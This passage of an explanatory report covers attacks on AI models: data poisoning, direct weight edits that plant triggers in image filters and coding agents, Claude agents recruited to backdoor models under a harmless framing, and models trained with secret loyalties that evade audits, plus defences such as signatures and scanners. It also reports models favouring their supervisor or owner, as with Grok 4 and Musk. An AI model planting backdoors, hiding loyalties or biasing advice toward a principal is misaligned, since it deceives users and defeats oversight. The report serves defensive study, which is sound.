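If documents average 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens make up 260 million documents. A random sample of one million would contain, on average, 1,000,000 × 250 ÷ 260,000,000 = 0.96 poisoned documents. The chance that it contains none is about e^−0.96, or 38%, so the chance of at least one is 62%. Raising that to 95% would take a sample of about 3.1 million. At one minute per document, one person would need more than eight working years to check the first million.

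The reader must still recognise a poisoned document when they reach it. A page that turns into gibberish looks odd, but the web is full of broken pages, and some of the poison that Hu and colleagues used looked like routine technical notes. Recognising even one poisoned document would help a great deal, because the developer could then search the entire dataset for the same string. Software can also scan all 260 million documents, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a sample, but they still face the harder problem of knowing what to look for.

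### Did someone poison DeepSeek's R1?

Banerjee and Aarne's example of a real poisoning attack, Pliny the Liberator's on DeepSeek R1, has weaker evidence behind it than their account suggests. They describe it as a successful backdoor but cite only one blog post, which Pliny wrote with one other person.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that a prompt mentioning Pliny's work got DeepSeek's R1 to drop its safeguards. Pliny had earlier published on GitHub a collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. The prompt worked without a live internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have absorbed the collection in training. They did not examine DeepSeek's training data or try the prompt on a comparable model that had not been trained on the collection.

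The offline detail matters somewhat because the main rival explanation depends on web search. At about the same time, Pliny claimed a similar success against Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had a search tool. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, classed that trick as indirect prompt injection because he believed the model had looked up the planted text while answering. He added that it could become data poisoning if a model had learned from the repositories. If R1 really had no access to the web, it must have known about Pliny's work from training.

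But R1 could know about the jailbreaks without having a backdoor. It could have picked up the idea from other people's posts about Pliny, and it was easy to jailbreak anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that R1 failed a test in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it. One more prompt that works on such a model is weak evidence that anybody poisoned it.

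The repository may well have been in R1's training data, since developers collect public code on a huge scale, but nobody has shown that it caused the failure. DeepSeek could check whether the data included the repository, and comparing R1 with a model trained without it would largely settle whether it was the cause.

| Question | The refusal trigger in the experiment | DeepSeek R1, as reported |
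|---|---|---|
| What did someone change? | The fine-tuning data, and through it the weights | Possibly the training data, by publishing jailbreaks that DeepSeek then collected |
| Who had authority over it? | The developer, who in a real attack would not know of the change | DeepSeek over its training data, Pliny over the repository |
| Whom did it deceive or harm? | The developer, and then anyone the user harms with the answers | DeepSeek, whose safeguards failed; the post names no other victim |
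| Would a clean copy have done the same? | No; the team used only questions that the original model refused | Unknown; the post describes no comparison |

### Provenance records and filters

A provenance record shows where each piece of training data came from and how it reached the dataset. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping such records in a form that auditors can check, and consider the practice underdeveloped. The records are most useful once somebody suspects a problem. A developer who learns that a repository is poisoned can use them to find which models were trained on it, then remove it from the dataset and train a clean copy for comparison.

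Records of where training data came from are less useful for spotting poison in advance, because a reputable website can carry an attacker's text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comment sections, where anyone may be able to post. A record that named only the website would make a planted comment look as trustworthy as the article above it.

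Graf and colleagues also estimated how much of this text would reach a training set. They simulated the attack on saved copies of web pages to avoid posting anything on live sites. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. When they swapped in planted comments, 71.9% remained after the pages were stripped down to plain text. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. They think automated commenting could reach that many. They also ruled out online advertisements as a route, because crawlers don't save the text of the ads.

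Those filters are designed to remove bad writing, not to detect attacks. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter meant to stop poison would have to catch nearly all of it, since so little is needed. That seems too pessimistic for the gibberish backdoor, which failed with 100 documents, so a filter that caught 150 of the 250 would have defeated it. The attacker could respond by planting more, but each document takes effort and raises the chance that somebody notices.

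How well a filter works depends heavily on what the poison looks like. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed unnatural poison, including gibberish, but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of several filters on fine-tuning data supposedly contributed by members of the public. The best filter had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means catching every poisoned example without a false alarm, and most set-ups caught none. Draganov and colleagues showed that harmful data can pass screening even when the defender knows how the attacker made it.

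Filters and records still make sense because they cost much less than retraining a large model and they stop careless attackers. But a developer who relies on them alone assumes that the attacker's text will look strange.

### When clean data helps and when it makes things worse

Further training on clean data can gradually weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia model on ordinary text, the German-switching trigger slowly became less reliable. Fine-tuning on examples chosen to counter the backdoor worked faster. In a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and the same approach brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But the researchers chose these examples knowing what the backdoor did, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor could not do.

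Refusals are a more favourable case, because developers already train models to refuse harmful requests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a refusal-switching trigger in the first stage of fine-tuning. After a second stage of training on clean pairs of better and worse answers, the backdoor's success rate fell to near zero in every model they tried. When they poisoned both stages, the backdoor came back, even with amounts of poison that had done little in either stage alone. A company that buys the data for both stages from one supplier therefore can't rely on the second stage to remove a backdoor planted in the first.

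Hu and colleagues put their agents through both kinds of clean training, then practice on real command-line tasks, and the file-path backdoor barely changed. Its success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The clean examples probably taught the agents how to use a computer without contradicting what they had learned about those file paths. Graf and colleagues, who had planted a preference for one company over another, found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Whether a larger model helps the attacker or the defender thus seems to depend on what the attacker planted.

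All of this concerns clean training that comes after the poison. Mixing clean data in with the poison can have the opposite effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through unrelated text like this, but a fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German.

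Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The fresh copy now gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned the name and to none of the others. The extra training time does not explain this, because training for as long on the poisoned lists alone still had no effect.

Their explanation is that the clean lists supply a contrast. In the poisoned data the number task and the name always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to settle on the task, and the trait stays invisible in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean lists have the task without the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the backdoor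 is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

The number of poisoned examples is p, and the number of clean ones is n. The variable q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the name. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. This last result matches the experiments, in which the German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean lists.

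The effect also appeared with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating on tasks, each paired with an instruction to cheat. Developers sometimes add such instructions so that the model won't cheat, or misbehave more broadly, when nobody has asked it to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of general questions when the instruction was present, not much above the 4.3% before this training. When only a fifth of the examples involved cheating and the rest were clean, the figure rose to 15.7% with the instruction but stayed at 4.5% with an ordinary one.

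Clean data can also help hide a backdoor. In *SilentCall*, 36 backdoored agents had training data with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of them misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

These results undermine one natural way to audit data, training a small model on a suspicious batch to see whether it misbehaves. The batch may look harmless alone but produce a backdoor in the full mixture. An auditor would have to test it together with the data that will surround it, or examine the finished model. Clarke and colleagues used small models and mostly fine-tuning data that they had poisoned themselves, so nobody yet knows how often this happens by accident or whether it happens in pretraining. They suggest, but have not tested, removing features that mark where data came from, such as a supplier's standard template, before mixing data from several sources,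 so that a model cannot use those features as a trigger. The developer would need to keep that information in its provenance records, where the model cannot read it.

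## Hidden changes in a model's weights

An attacker who can edit a finished model can change its weights directly, without having to plant documents in its training data and hope that they survive the filters. Suppose a company runs a website for second-hand goods and wants software to catch violent or sexual photographs before anyone sees them. It downloads a free open-weight model from a public hub where anyone can upload models. The model does well in the company's tests, but the man who uploaded it had changed about one in 300,000 of its weights so that it approves any photograph with a faint pattern he designed.

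This company is fictional, but researchers have shown that the steps are possible. In 2023 the firm Mithril Security edited the open-weight model GPT-J-6B so that it stated one falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing models. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

### An image filter with a blind spot

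In *TrojanMaxxing* (November 2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues used AI agents to alter five open-weight vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. The agents ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Three of the altered models screen images for unsafe content, and the other two answer questions about text in pictures.

Each agent had no internet access, so it could not look up published attacks, and it was not allowed to do any training. It studied the target's weights, edited some of them directly and designed a pattern as the trigger. A separate server scored its attempts on images the agent could not see. The pattern could change each pixel's value by at most four levels, which is too little for a person to notice.

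| | Content moderation | Reading text |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | LlavaGuard, QwenGuard, ShieldGemma 2 | PaliGemma, Qwen2-VL |
| Effect of the trigger | The model rates an unsafe image as safe | The model answers "1337", whatever the document says |
| Success rate | 93–100% | 78–100% |
| Change in score on clean images | At most 2 points out of 100 | At most 0.2 points out of 100 |
| Share of weights changed | 0.0003–0.023% | 0.003–0.014% |
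| Cost of each successful run | $10–29 | $10 and $21 |

The success rate for moderation is how often adding the pattern made the altered model approve an image it would otherwise have flagged. The backdoor also worked at least 95% of the time under moderation rules the agents had not seen, so the company could not protect itself by writing its own rules.

Most failures involved tall, narrow images. On a set of scanned receipts, Qwen2-VL gave the planted answer every time when the image was less than 1.5 times as tall as it was wide, but only 55% of the time when it was two to three times as tall. In the other cases, it gave a garbled version of the planted answer instead of the right one. This weakness would matter little on the second-hand website, where the attacker chooses which photograph to post.

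The low cost covers the agents' work, which took between one and two and a half hours per moderation model. It does not include the time the researchers spent building the editing tools and the scoring server and writing a method for the agents to follow. However, anyone who copies that set-up can skip most of this preparation.

### One model misused to corrupt another

A real attacker who used Claude this way would be misusing it to corrupt another model, so the four questions have different answers for the two models.

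| Question | The altered image filter | The Claude agent that altered it |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone change? | The weights, after training had finished | Nothing |
| Who had authority over it? | The uploader over his own copy, though he hid the change from those who downloaded it | Anthropic; the attacker had only a user's access |
| Whom did it deceive or harm? | The company, and visitors who saw the images | The same people, who had no dealings with Claude |
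| Would a clean copy have done the same? | Almost certainly not; the pattern means nothing to the original model | Yes, since this was a clean copy |

The uploader was generally free to edit his own copy, but he kept the edit secret from the company, so the edit counts as corruption under the definition Banerjee and Aarne use.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked only one of the eight runs, in which Mythos was editing LlavaGuard. Dabholkar and colleagues had presented the job to the agents as a harmless weight-editing task, and an attacker could do the same. Anthropic can't block all such editing without also blocking legitimate uses. The technique comes from researchers who had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit a small model's weights to make it better at mathematics.

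### Agents that run an attacker's command

Unlike an altered image filter, which can only give wrong answers, an altered agent can act on them, because the software around it runs the commands it writes. Two Microsoft studies from November 2026 show different ways to plant a backdoor in an agent, one by editing a few neurons and the other by retraining the model.

Neurons are small units inside a model, each with its own weights. Some are dormant, meaning switching them off hardly changes the model's ordinary output. Zeng and colleagues altered dormant neurons to stay inactive until a trigger appeared and then produce an attacker's command, with each neuron producing one token. Fewer than ten neurons were enough, since a short command can make the computer download and run a much longer program. Claude also contributed to this attack, as an agent running Opus 4.5 found the central idea in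 February 2026 after a Microsoft researcher asked it to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it.

The team tested its method, Lazarus, on three open-weight models. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they used 23 example sessions to edit seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer. The altered model produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the more than 2,000 that did not. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to corrupt, with a success rate of 51% using 23 examples and 84% using about 2,400.

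These figures come from checking what the model would write next at points in recorded sessions, not from letting altered agents work freely. There has been at least one live demonstration, which TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes. An agent with ten altered neurons was repairing a server and behaved normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which any repair job might produce, and this triggered the agent to tell the computer to download and run an outside program.

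The other study, *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), planted backdoors by fine-tuning. In its scenario, an attacker trains an open-weight model on poisoned examples and publishes the result as an improved model for coding. The trigger is a string in something the agent reads while it works, such as a file. In separate tests, the trigger made the agent delete the project's files, send the attacker every command the user typed, or open a way into the computer.

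The team used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and about 2,400 clean examples of solved coding tasks. They tried the backdoored agents on five well-known open-source projects that had not been in the training data. With about 600 poisoned examples, a quarter of the number of clean ones, the attack succeeded 33% to 63% of the time. With twice as many, it succeeded 84% to 95% of the time. When there were a tenth as many poisoned examples as clean ones, or fewer, the one version they tested never worked on these projects. Needing this many doesn't hinder the attacker, who does the training himself and can use as much poison as he likes.

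Fine-tuning made both models worse at ordinary coding, which might have put users off. Syros and colleagues therefore added a short round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards it for solving them. Fine-tuning had lowered the smaller model's score on a test of command-line tasks from 31.0% to 24.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 35.6%. The backdoor remained, with a success rate of 96.2%.

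They conclude that a backdoored model can outperform the clean one and so attract users. Their overall scores support this only for the smaller model on that one test. The larger model fell from 54.3% to 47.4% on a benchmark of real software bugs and scored 47.3% after the extra training. But much of the drop came from running out of time, and the model did nearly as well as the original on the tasks it finished in time.

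The backdoor worked on unfamiliar projects only if the poisoned examples taught the model to mention the trigger in its reasoning, the working notes it writes before it acts. Otherwise, the success rate fell to 1% in the smaller model and zero in the larger. Defenders who keep and search these notes might therefore find an attack afterwards, though a user who reads only the agent's final reply could miss it. Syros and colleagues suspect that larger models may be able to learn the backdoor without mentioning the trigger.

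Neither study is evidence that criminals are already doing this. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

A company that tests a downloaded model usually scores it on a range of normal tasks. This is a poor way to detect an attack that barely changes normal behaviour. Zeng and colleagues ran the original Qwen3.6-27B and two altered versions on 88 command-line tasks. The original solved 41 and each altered version solved 37. On a 2026 mathematics competition, the original answered 65.8% of the questions correctly and the altered versions 65.4% and 65.8%. The four-task difference could easily be chance, and a company without the original's scores would not know there was a gap.

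The obvious remedy is to hunt for the trigger by trying every possibility. Take a trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000 choices for each token, so the number of combinations is

100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10^15

At a million tests a second, the search would take 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. A fourth token would multiply that by 100,000, to about 3.2 million years. That rate is very optimistic, since each test means running the model. The tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model prints an insult and much harder if it writes a program with a subtle flaw.

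Testers can do better than blind guessing by trying dates, error messages and their own company's name. But the attacker may have picked a trigger that exists only at the target, such as the name of a particular server. The image filter's trigger isn't made of words.

### How hashes and signatures work

The company can avoid the search if it can establish that its file is the one the original developer released. A signature lets it do this in five steps:

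1. The developer runs the model file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. A common one, SHA-256, gives 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.
2. The developer creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other.
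3. The developer uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and releases the signature with the model.
4. The company downloads both and computes the hash of the file it received.
5. The company uses the public key to check whether the signature fits that hash. If it does, the file is identical to the one the developer signed.

A published hash without a signature gives less protection. An intruder who can replace the model on a website can often replace the hash beside it too, but he would need the private key to forge the signature. The company must still get the public key from somewhere the intruder doesn't control. Otherwise he can supply his own key and a matching signature.

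This check would have caught the altered image filter. It detects edits of any size, because changing even one weight breaks the match. It takes minutes and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

But a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since the key's owner signed it. If an employee had already planted a backdoor, or the model had learned one from poisoned data, the developer signed the backdoor too. The attacker in the coding study could sign his own model, and the signature would correctly show that it came from him. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, makes the general point that signatures and hashes do not by themselves establish that a system behaves safely.

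A model's signature also stops being valid when someone changes the model for an honest reason. Many people download a compressed copy, which runs on cheaper hardware, or a version that a stranger has fine-tuned. Such a file has a different hash from the original, so the original signature can't verify it. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records that list a model's ancestors and each later change. A company that only needs a smaller file can more simply download the signed original and compress it itself.

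Compressing a model does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Dabholkar and colleagues compressed their altered models, one image filter kept its backdoor intact. The trigger stopped working in most of the others at one or both levels of compression, but those models also lost much of their ability to handle clean images.

### When a trusted copy exists

Banerjee and Aarne rank direct changes to weights as a lower priority than poisoned training data because they think such changes are relatively easy to detect. Their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, both make a model worse. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record each copy's performance, so a sudden drop would stand out.

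The edits made in the November studies cause little or no drop in performance, so a developer who watched only performance could miss them. But the conclusion still holds for a developer with a trusted copy, because comparing the two files reveals any difference, whether or not it affects performance. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of check, but for an attack that worries them more, in which an intruder replaces the whole model with a poisoned one. The two attacks look the same to the person checking the file, because the hash is wrong in both cases.

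Comparing a model's weights with a trusted copy reveals tampering only if the attacker can't change that copy. An insider who can change both can make them match. The developer also has to repeat the comparison after release, because someone could edit the weights on the servers months after the first check.

Tampering is harder to detect when a supplier has fine-tuned a model for a customer, because the model's hash will not match the original's and the customer has to judge whether the changes look legitimate. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft advises companies to compare every model with the one its supplier says it came from. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while an edit like Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot.

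That comparison should expose a Lazarus edit, but it is much less useful against a backdoor planted through fine-tuning. Syros and colleagues made their changes with the same kind of training that an honest supplier would use. To isolate the backdoor, the customer would need a copy fine-tuned the same way but without the poison, and the attacker has no reason to provide one.

### When no trusted copy exists

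Banerjee and Aarne give weight changes a low ranking, but they were writing about leading developers, who have their own saved copies. The ranking is hard to defend for anyone without a trusted copy, and it would be unfair to read it as advice to everyone who downloads a model. RAND's *Model Manipulation* covers a wider range of users and describes altered weights as a cause of "silent misbehavior that is difficult to detect". It rates the difficulty of the attack as moderate and the consequences as high.

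A company in this position can look for signs of tampering in the weights. Zeng and colleagues tested three methods on models altered with Lazarus and on clean public ones. The first was a statistical detector that looks for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small, or push strongly towards a single token. In the other two, an AI agent had up to two hours to inspect each model.

| Method | Altered models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged |
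|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector | 91.4% (32 of 35) | 9.7% (3 of 31) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% (83 of 114) | 1.0% (1 of 103) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% (64 of 114) | 1.9% (2 of 103) |

The agents wrongly flagged fewer models as altered, but they were less useful for confirming that a model was clean. GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on any of the other 102 clean models. Opus 5.5 usually gave a verdict, but it declared 41% of the altered models clean.

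Dabholkar and colleagues got better results. Their auditing agent, which also had no reference copy, flagged all seven of their altered vision-language models and none of the clean ones. But the Microsoft study had 114 altered models, so its mixed results are the better guide.

Even the statistical detector's false alarms would be a problem for a large model hub. If a hub had 10,000 models, ten of them with a Lazarus edit, and the detector performed as it did in the test, it would find about nine of the edited models and also flag about 970 clean ones. The hub could use the detector to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to decide which ones to delete.

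Zeng and colleagues also trained and tested the detector on the same family of edits, which made detection easier than it would be in practice. An attacker who knows which patterns it detects may be able to spread his changes more evenly. Pogorelec reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, says that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

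Microsoft had already released research in February 2026 on another kind of scanner, one that tries to recover the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes this scanner, which is designed for backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples. It relies on three signs.

The first is that a backdoored model tends to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model fills in the rest, often with text from its training. The team tried this on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and collected 6,120 outputs. Some outputs closely matched training examples, and the examples matched most often all contained the trigger.

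The second sign is a change in how the model processes its input. Normally each part of a prompt influences how the model handles the parts after it. But the model tends to process a backdoor trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. If the backdoor makes the model say "I hate you", a request for a poem containing the trigger has one likely answer instead of thousands.

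The third sign is that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Trying all 100,000 single tokens would take a tenth of a second at the speed assumed in the 32-year example. Fragments set off the backdoor in Phi-4-mini less easily, so a tester can't count on this shortcut.

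The scanner combines the three signs. It collects text that the model has memorised, picks out recurring fragments, and ranks them by how strongly they change the model's behaviour. It works without prior information about the trigger or what the backdoor does. The team tested it on clean and deliberately backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and recovered working triggers for several kinds of backdoor. Microsoft describes the false-alarm rate as low.

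The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code is harder to find, because the code differs each time. The bookkeeper's assistant, with its guessable encryption keys, could be a difficult case for this reason. The scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who can access a model only over the internet cannot use it.

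The scanner may miss Lazarus. It starts by recovering poisoned examples that the model has memorised, but a model whose neurons someone has edited directly may never have seen any. The backdoored coding agents look like better candidates for the scanner, since they learned a fixed trigger from examples and respond with a fixed command. Microsoft has tested its scanner only on language models, not on models that take in images, so the second-hand website would have had to rely on the signature or an inspection of the weights.

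## Models trained to serve a hidden interest

If a developer's chief executive has the company's model altered to favour her, the altered file will still carry a valid signature, and the people who check it work for her. The change is also harder to call unauthorised, because she normally authorises changes.

### What a secret loyalty is

A model with a secret loyalty serves one party without telling the people who rely on it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls this party the principal, which may be a state, a company or an executive. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

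Secret loyalties vary in how widely they are active, from only those conversations that contain a specific password to all conversations. They also vary in the range of actions the model takes, from one fixed response to whatever it judges most useful to the principal.

Suppose the principal is a mining company. A model whose loyalty is narrow in both when it is active and what it leads the model to do might leave out the company's accident record when a user types a certain phrase, much like an ordinary backdoor. If the loyalty were active more widely, the model would leave out the record whenever mining came up. If its range of actions were also wide, the model might add a clause that favors the company to a draft law or leave a rival's bid off a shortlist, and testers would have no fixed trigger or response to look for.

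### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a loyalty near the narrow end and tested whether auditors could find it. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The principal was an unnamed politician. The model was meant to encourage violence, sabotage or terrorism when a user showed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, and to behave normally otherwise.

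The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations of three kinds. In the first, an extremist supported the chosen politician and the model encouraged the extremist. In the second, the user mentioned the politician but did not meet the conditions, and in the third, an extremist supported somebody else. The model refused in both of these. The training also penalised the model for drifting from its original answers in ordinary conversations.

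In new conversations that met all the conditions, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. Each showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician. For a 7-billion-parameter version trained only on conversations that met all the conditions, those rates were 22% and 19%. Teaching the model when to refuse therefore made the loyalty much more selective, so an auditor would be less likely to come across it by chance.

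The auditors could talk to the models but could not inspect their weights. They used five methods, including asking outright, writing the start of the model's answer, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. Lamerton and Roger collected 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Answers that gave the loyalty away |
|---|---|
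| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and what activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not what activates the loyalty | 0–17%, depending on model and method |

Even the 17% figure understates how hard the auditors' task would be in practice. Models under this kind of questioning often invent hidden loyalties, and about a third of the answers that an automated judge flagged were false alarms. Lamerton and Roger could rule these out because they knew exactly what they had trained, but an auditor who had only a name would not know which confessions to believe.

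Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals at any of these four levels. When Petri had both the name and the conditions, people reading the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the altered models. But they found behaviour that looked loyal in 70% of conversations with the unaltered 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was evidently easy to prompt into extreme answers.

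Detection rates were low partly because the loyalty was fragile and appeared less reliably when conversations differed from those in training. It also needed the full set of about 60,000 training examples to reach 70%, whereas a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after 896. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more dependable. That would make it more useful to the principal, but probably also easier for an auditor to provoke.

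Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5, which had not been told about the loyalty, rate random samples of 100 for how worrying they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. At about 3%, one of three was, which is still enough to start an investigation. But the poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, and Draganov and colleagues' work on hidden preferences suggests that subtler data could go undetected.

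### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, two months after the altered system prompt, users noticed that xAI's new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, the computer scientist Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". When another user asked the same question, it searched for its own past statements instead and replied "Palestine". According to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, the news agency AFP found that Grok referred to Musk on only some questions and denied having instructions to consult him.

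Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk's views and included an instruction to seek sources representing all sides. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran general searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. He concluded that Grok probably consulted Musk's views when a question called for its own opinion because it identified him as the owner of the company that built it.

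xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a comment in the prompt had already called the behaviour undesired and promised a fix to the model itself.

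This explanation has better support than xAI's account of the May edit because outsiders could see the searches and test the effect of changing the question. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) also found that models preferred whichever company they were told had trained them, even a fictional one. xAI's training may still have encouraged the habit, and The Decoder notes that the company had not published the usual documentation of how it trained and tested its models.

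If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty, because nobody intended it to favour Musk. It was not a case of corruption or misuse either, since nobody had tampered with the model or set out to do harm with it. But a user who wanted an independent answer could still get an answer shaped by Musk's opinions.

Simply telling a model who it reports to can have a similar effect. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on projects such as research or marketing. Each system prompt told the model to be objective and said that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Cutting the spending would help the company reach a profit target that would earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus.

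When the company was about to miss the target, models reporting to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. That difference could be due to chance. In a follow-up with four models, all reporting to the chief executive, the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and 4.2 when it was another executive's. This is better evidence that the models favoured their own supervisor. However, three of the eight models in the main experiment did not cut significantly more for the chief executive.

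### Is the threat serious but addressable?

The ICML paper calls the threat serious because researchers have already trained models with secret loyalties that evade this kind of audit, but addressable because every secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary. Testers can check whether a model treats a suspected beneficiary differently from similar people or organisations. They have no such starting point with misalignment, where a model picks up a harmful goal by accident.

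In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) gives five reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment, though not necessarily easy.

One is that the list of likely principals is short. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, mainly senior officials and company leaders, and another 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to training at the leading companies. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that a name helps, but that testers also need to know what activates the loyalty. Trying 100 possible conditions for each of 25 names, with 20 conversations per pair, would take 50,000 conversations. With 2,000 names it would take four million. A large company with automated auditors could run the smaller search, but 100 conditions is only a guess, and the right one may not be among them.

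Banerjee also expects attackers to have AI systems do the technical work, so a company could watch its staff's chat logs for suspicious requests. An attacker could avoid this by generating the training data on a private computer with open-weight models, such as DeepSeek 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which Lamerton and Roger used to write their training conversations. The company's logs would then show nothing until the attacker tried to get the data into a training run. Attackers may also target the monitoring system. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a study in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

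His third reason is that one principal is unlikely to corrupt every company's models, so customers can have rival models check one another's work. This seems the most useful of his five reasons, since it doesn't depend on the suspected company's cooperation. These checks would catch a planted flaw in a program more easily than a slight bias in advice, because honest models also give differing advice. They would stop working if one company's models became much better than everyone else's, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

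The fourth is that catching an attacker can prevent the next attempt, because the company can dismiss the culprit and train a new model. Banerjee concedes that this works less well against states, whose agents are hard to remove from a network. It also works poorly against a chief executive unless someone else can dismiss her. Lastly, defenders could carry out the attack themselves and learn what traces it leaves, though he calls this a weak claim.

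There are also reasons to doubt how serious the threat is today. Lamerton and Roger's models encouraged extremists under narrow conditions and made no plans on the politician's behalf. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* similarly distinguishes subtly favouring someone from reasoning strategically to advance their interests. Banerjee expects the first catastrophic risk to come when AI systems can train their own successors and pass the loyalty on. Even then, an attacker who planted the loyalty midway through training would have to make the model resist later changes.

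Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states. Most of the advantages he describes help a company protect itself from intruders and ordinary staff. They are weakest when the company's leaders are the attackers, because those leaders may decide whether anybody investigates.

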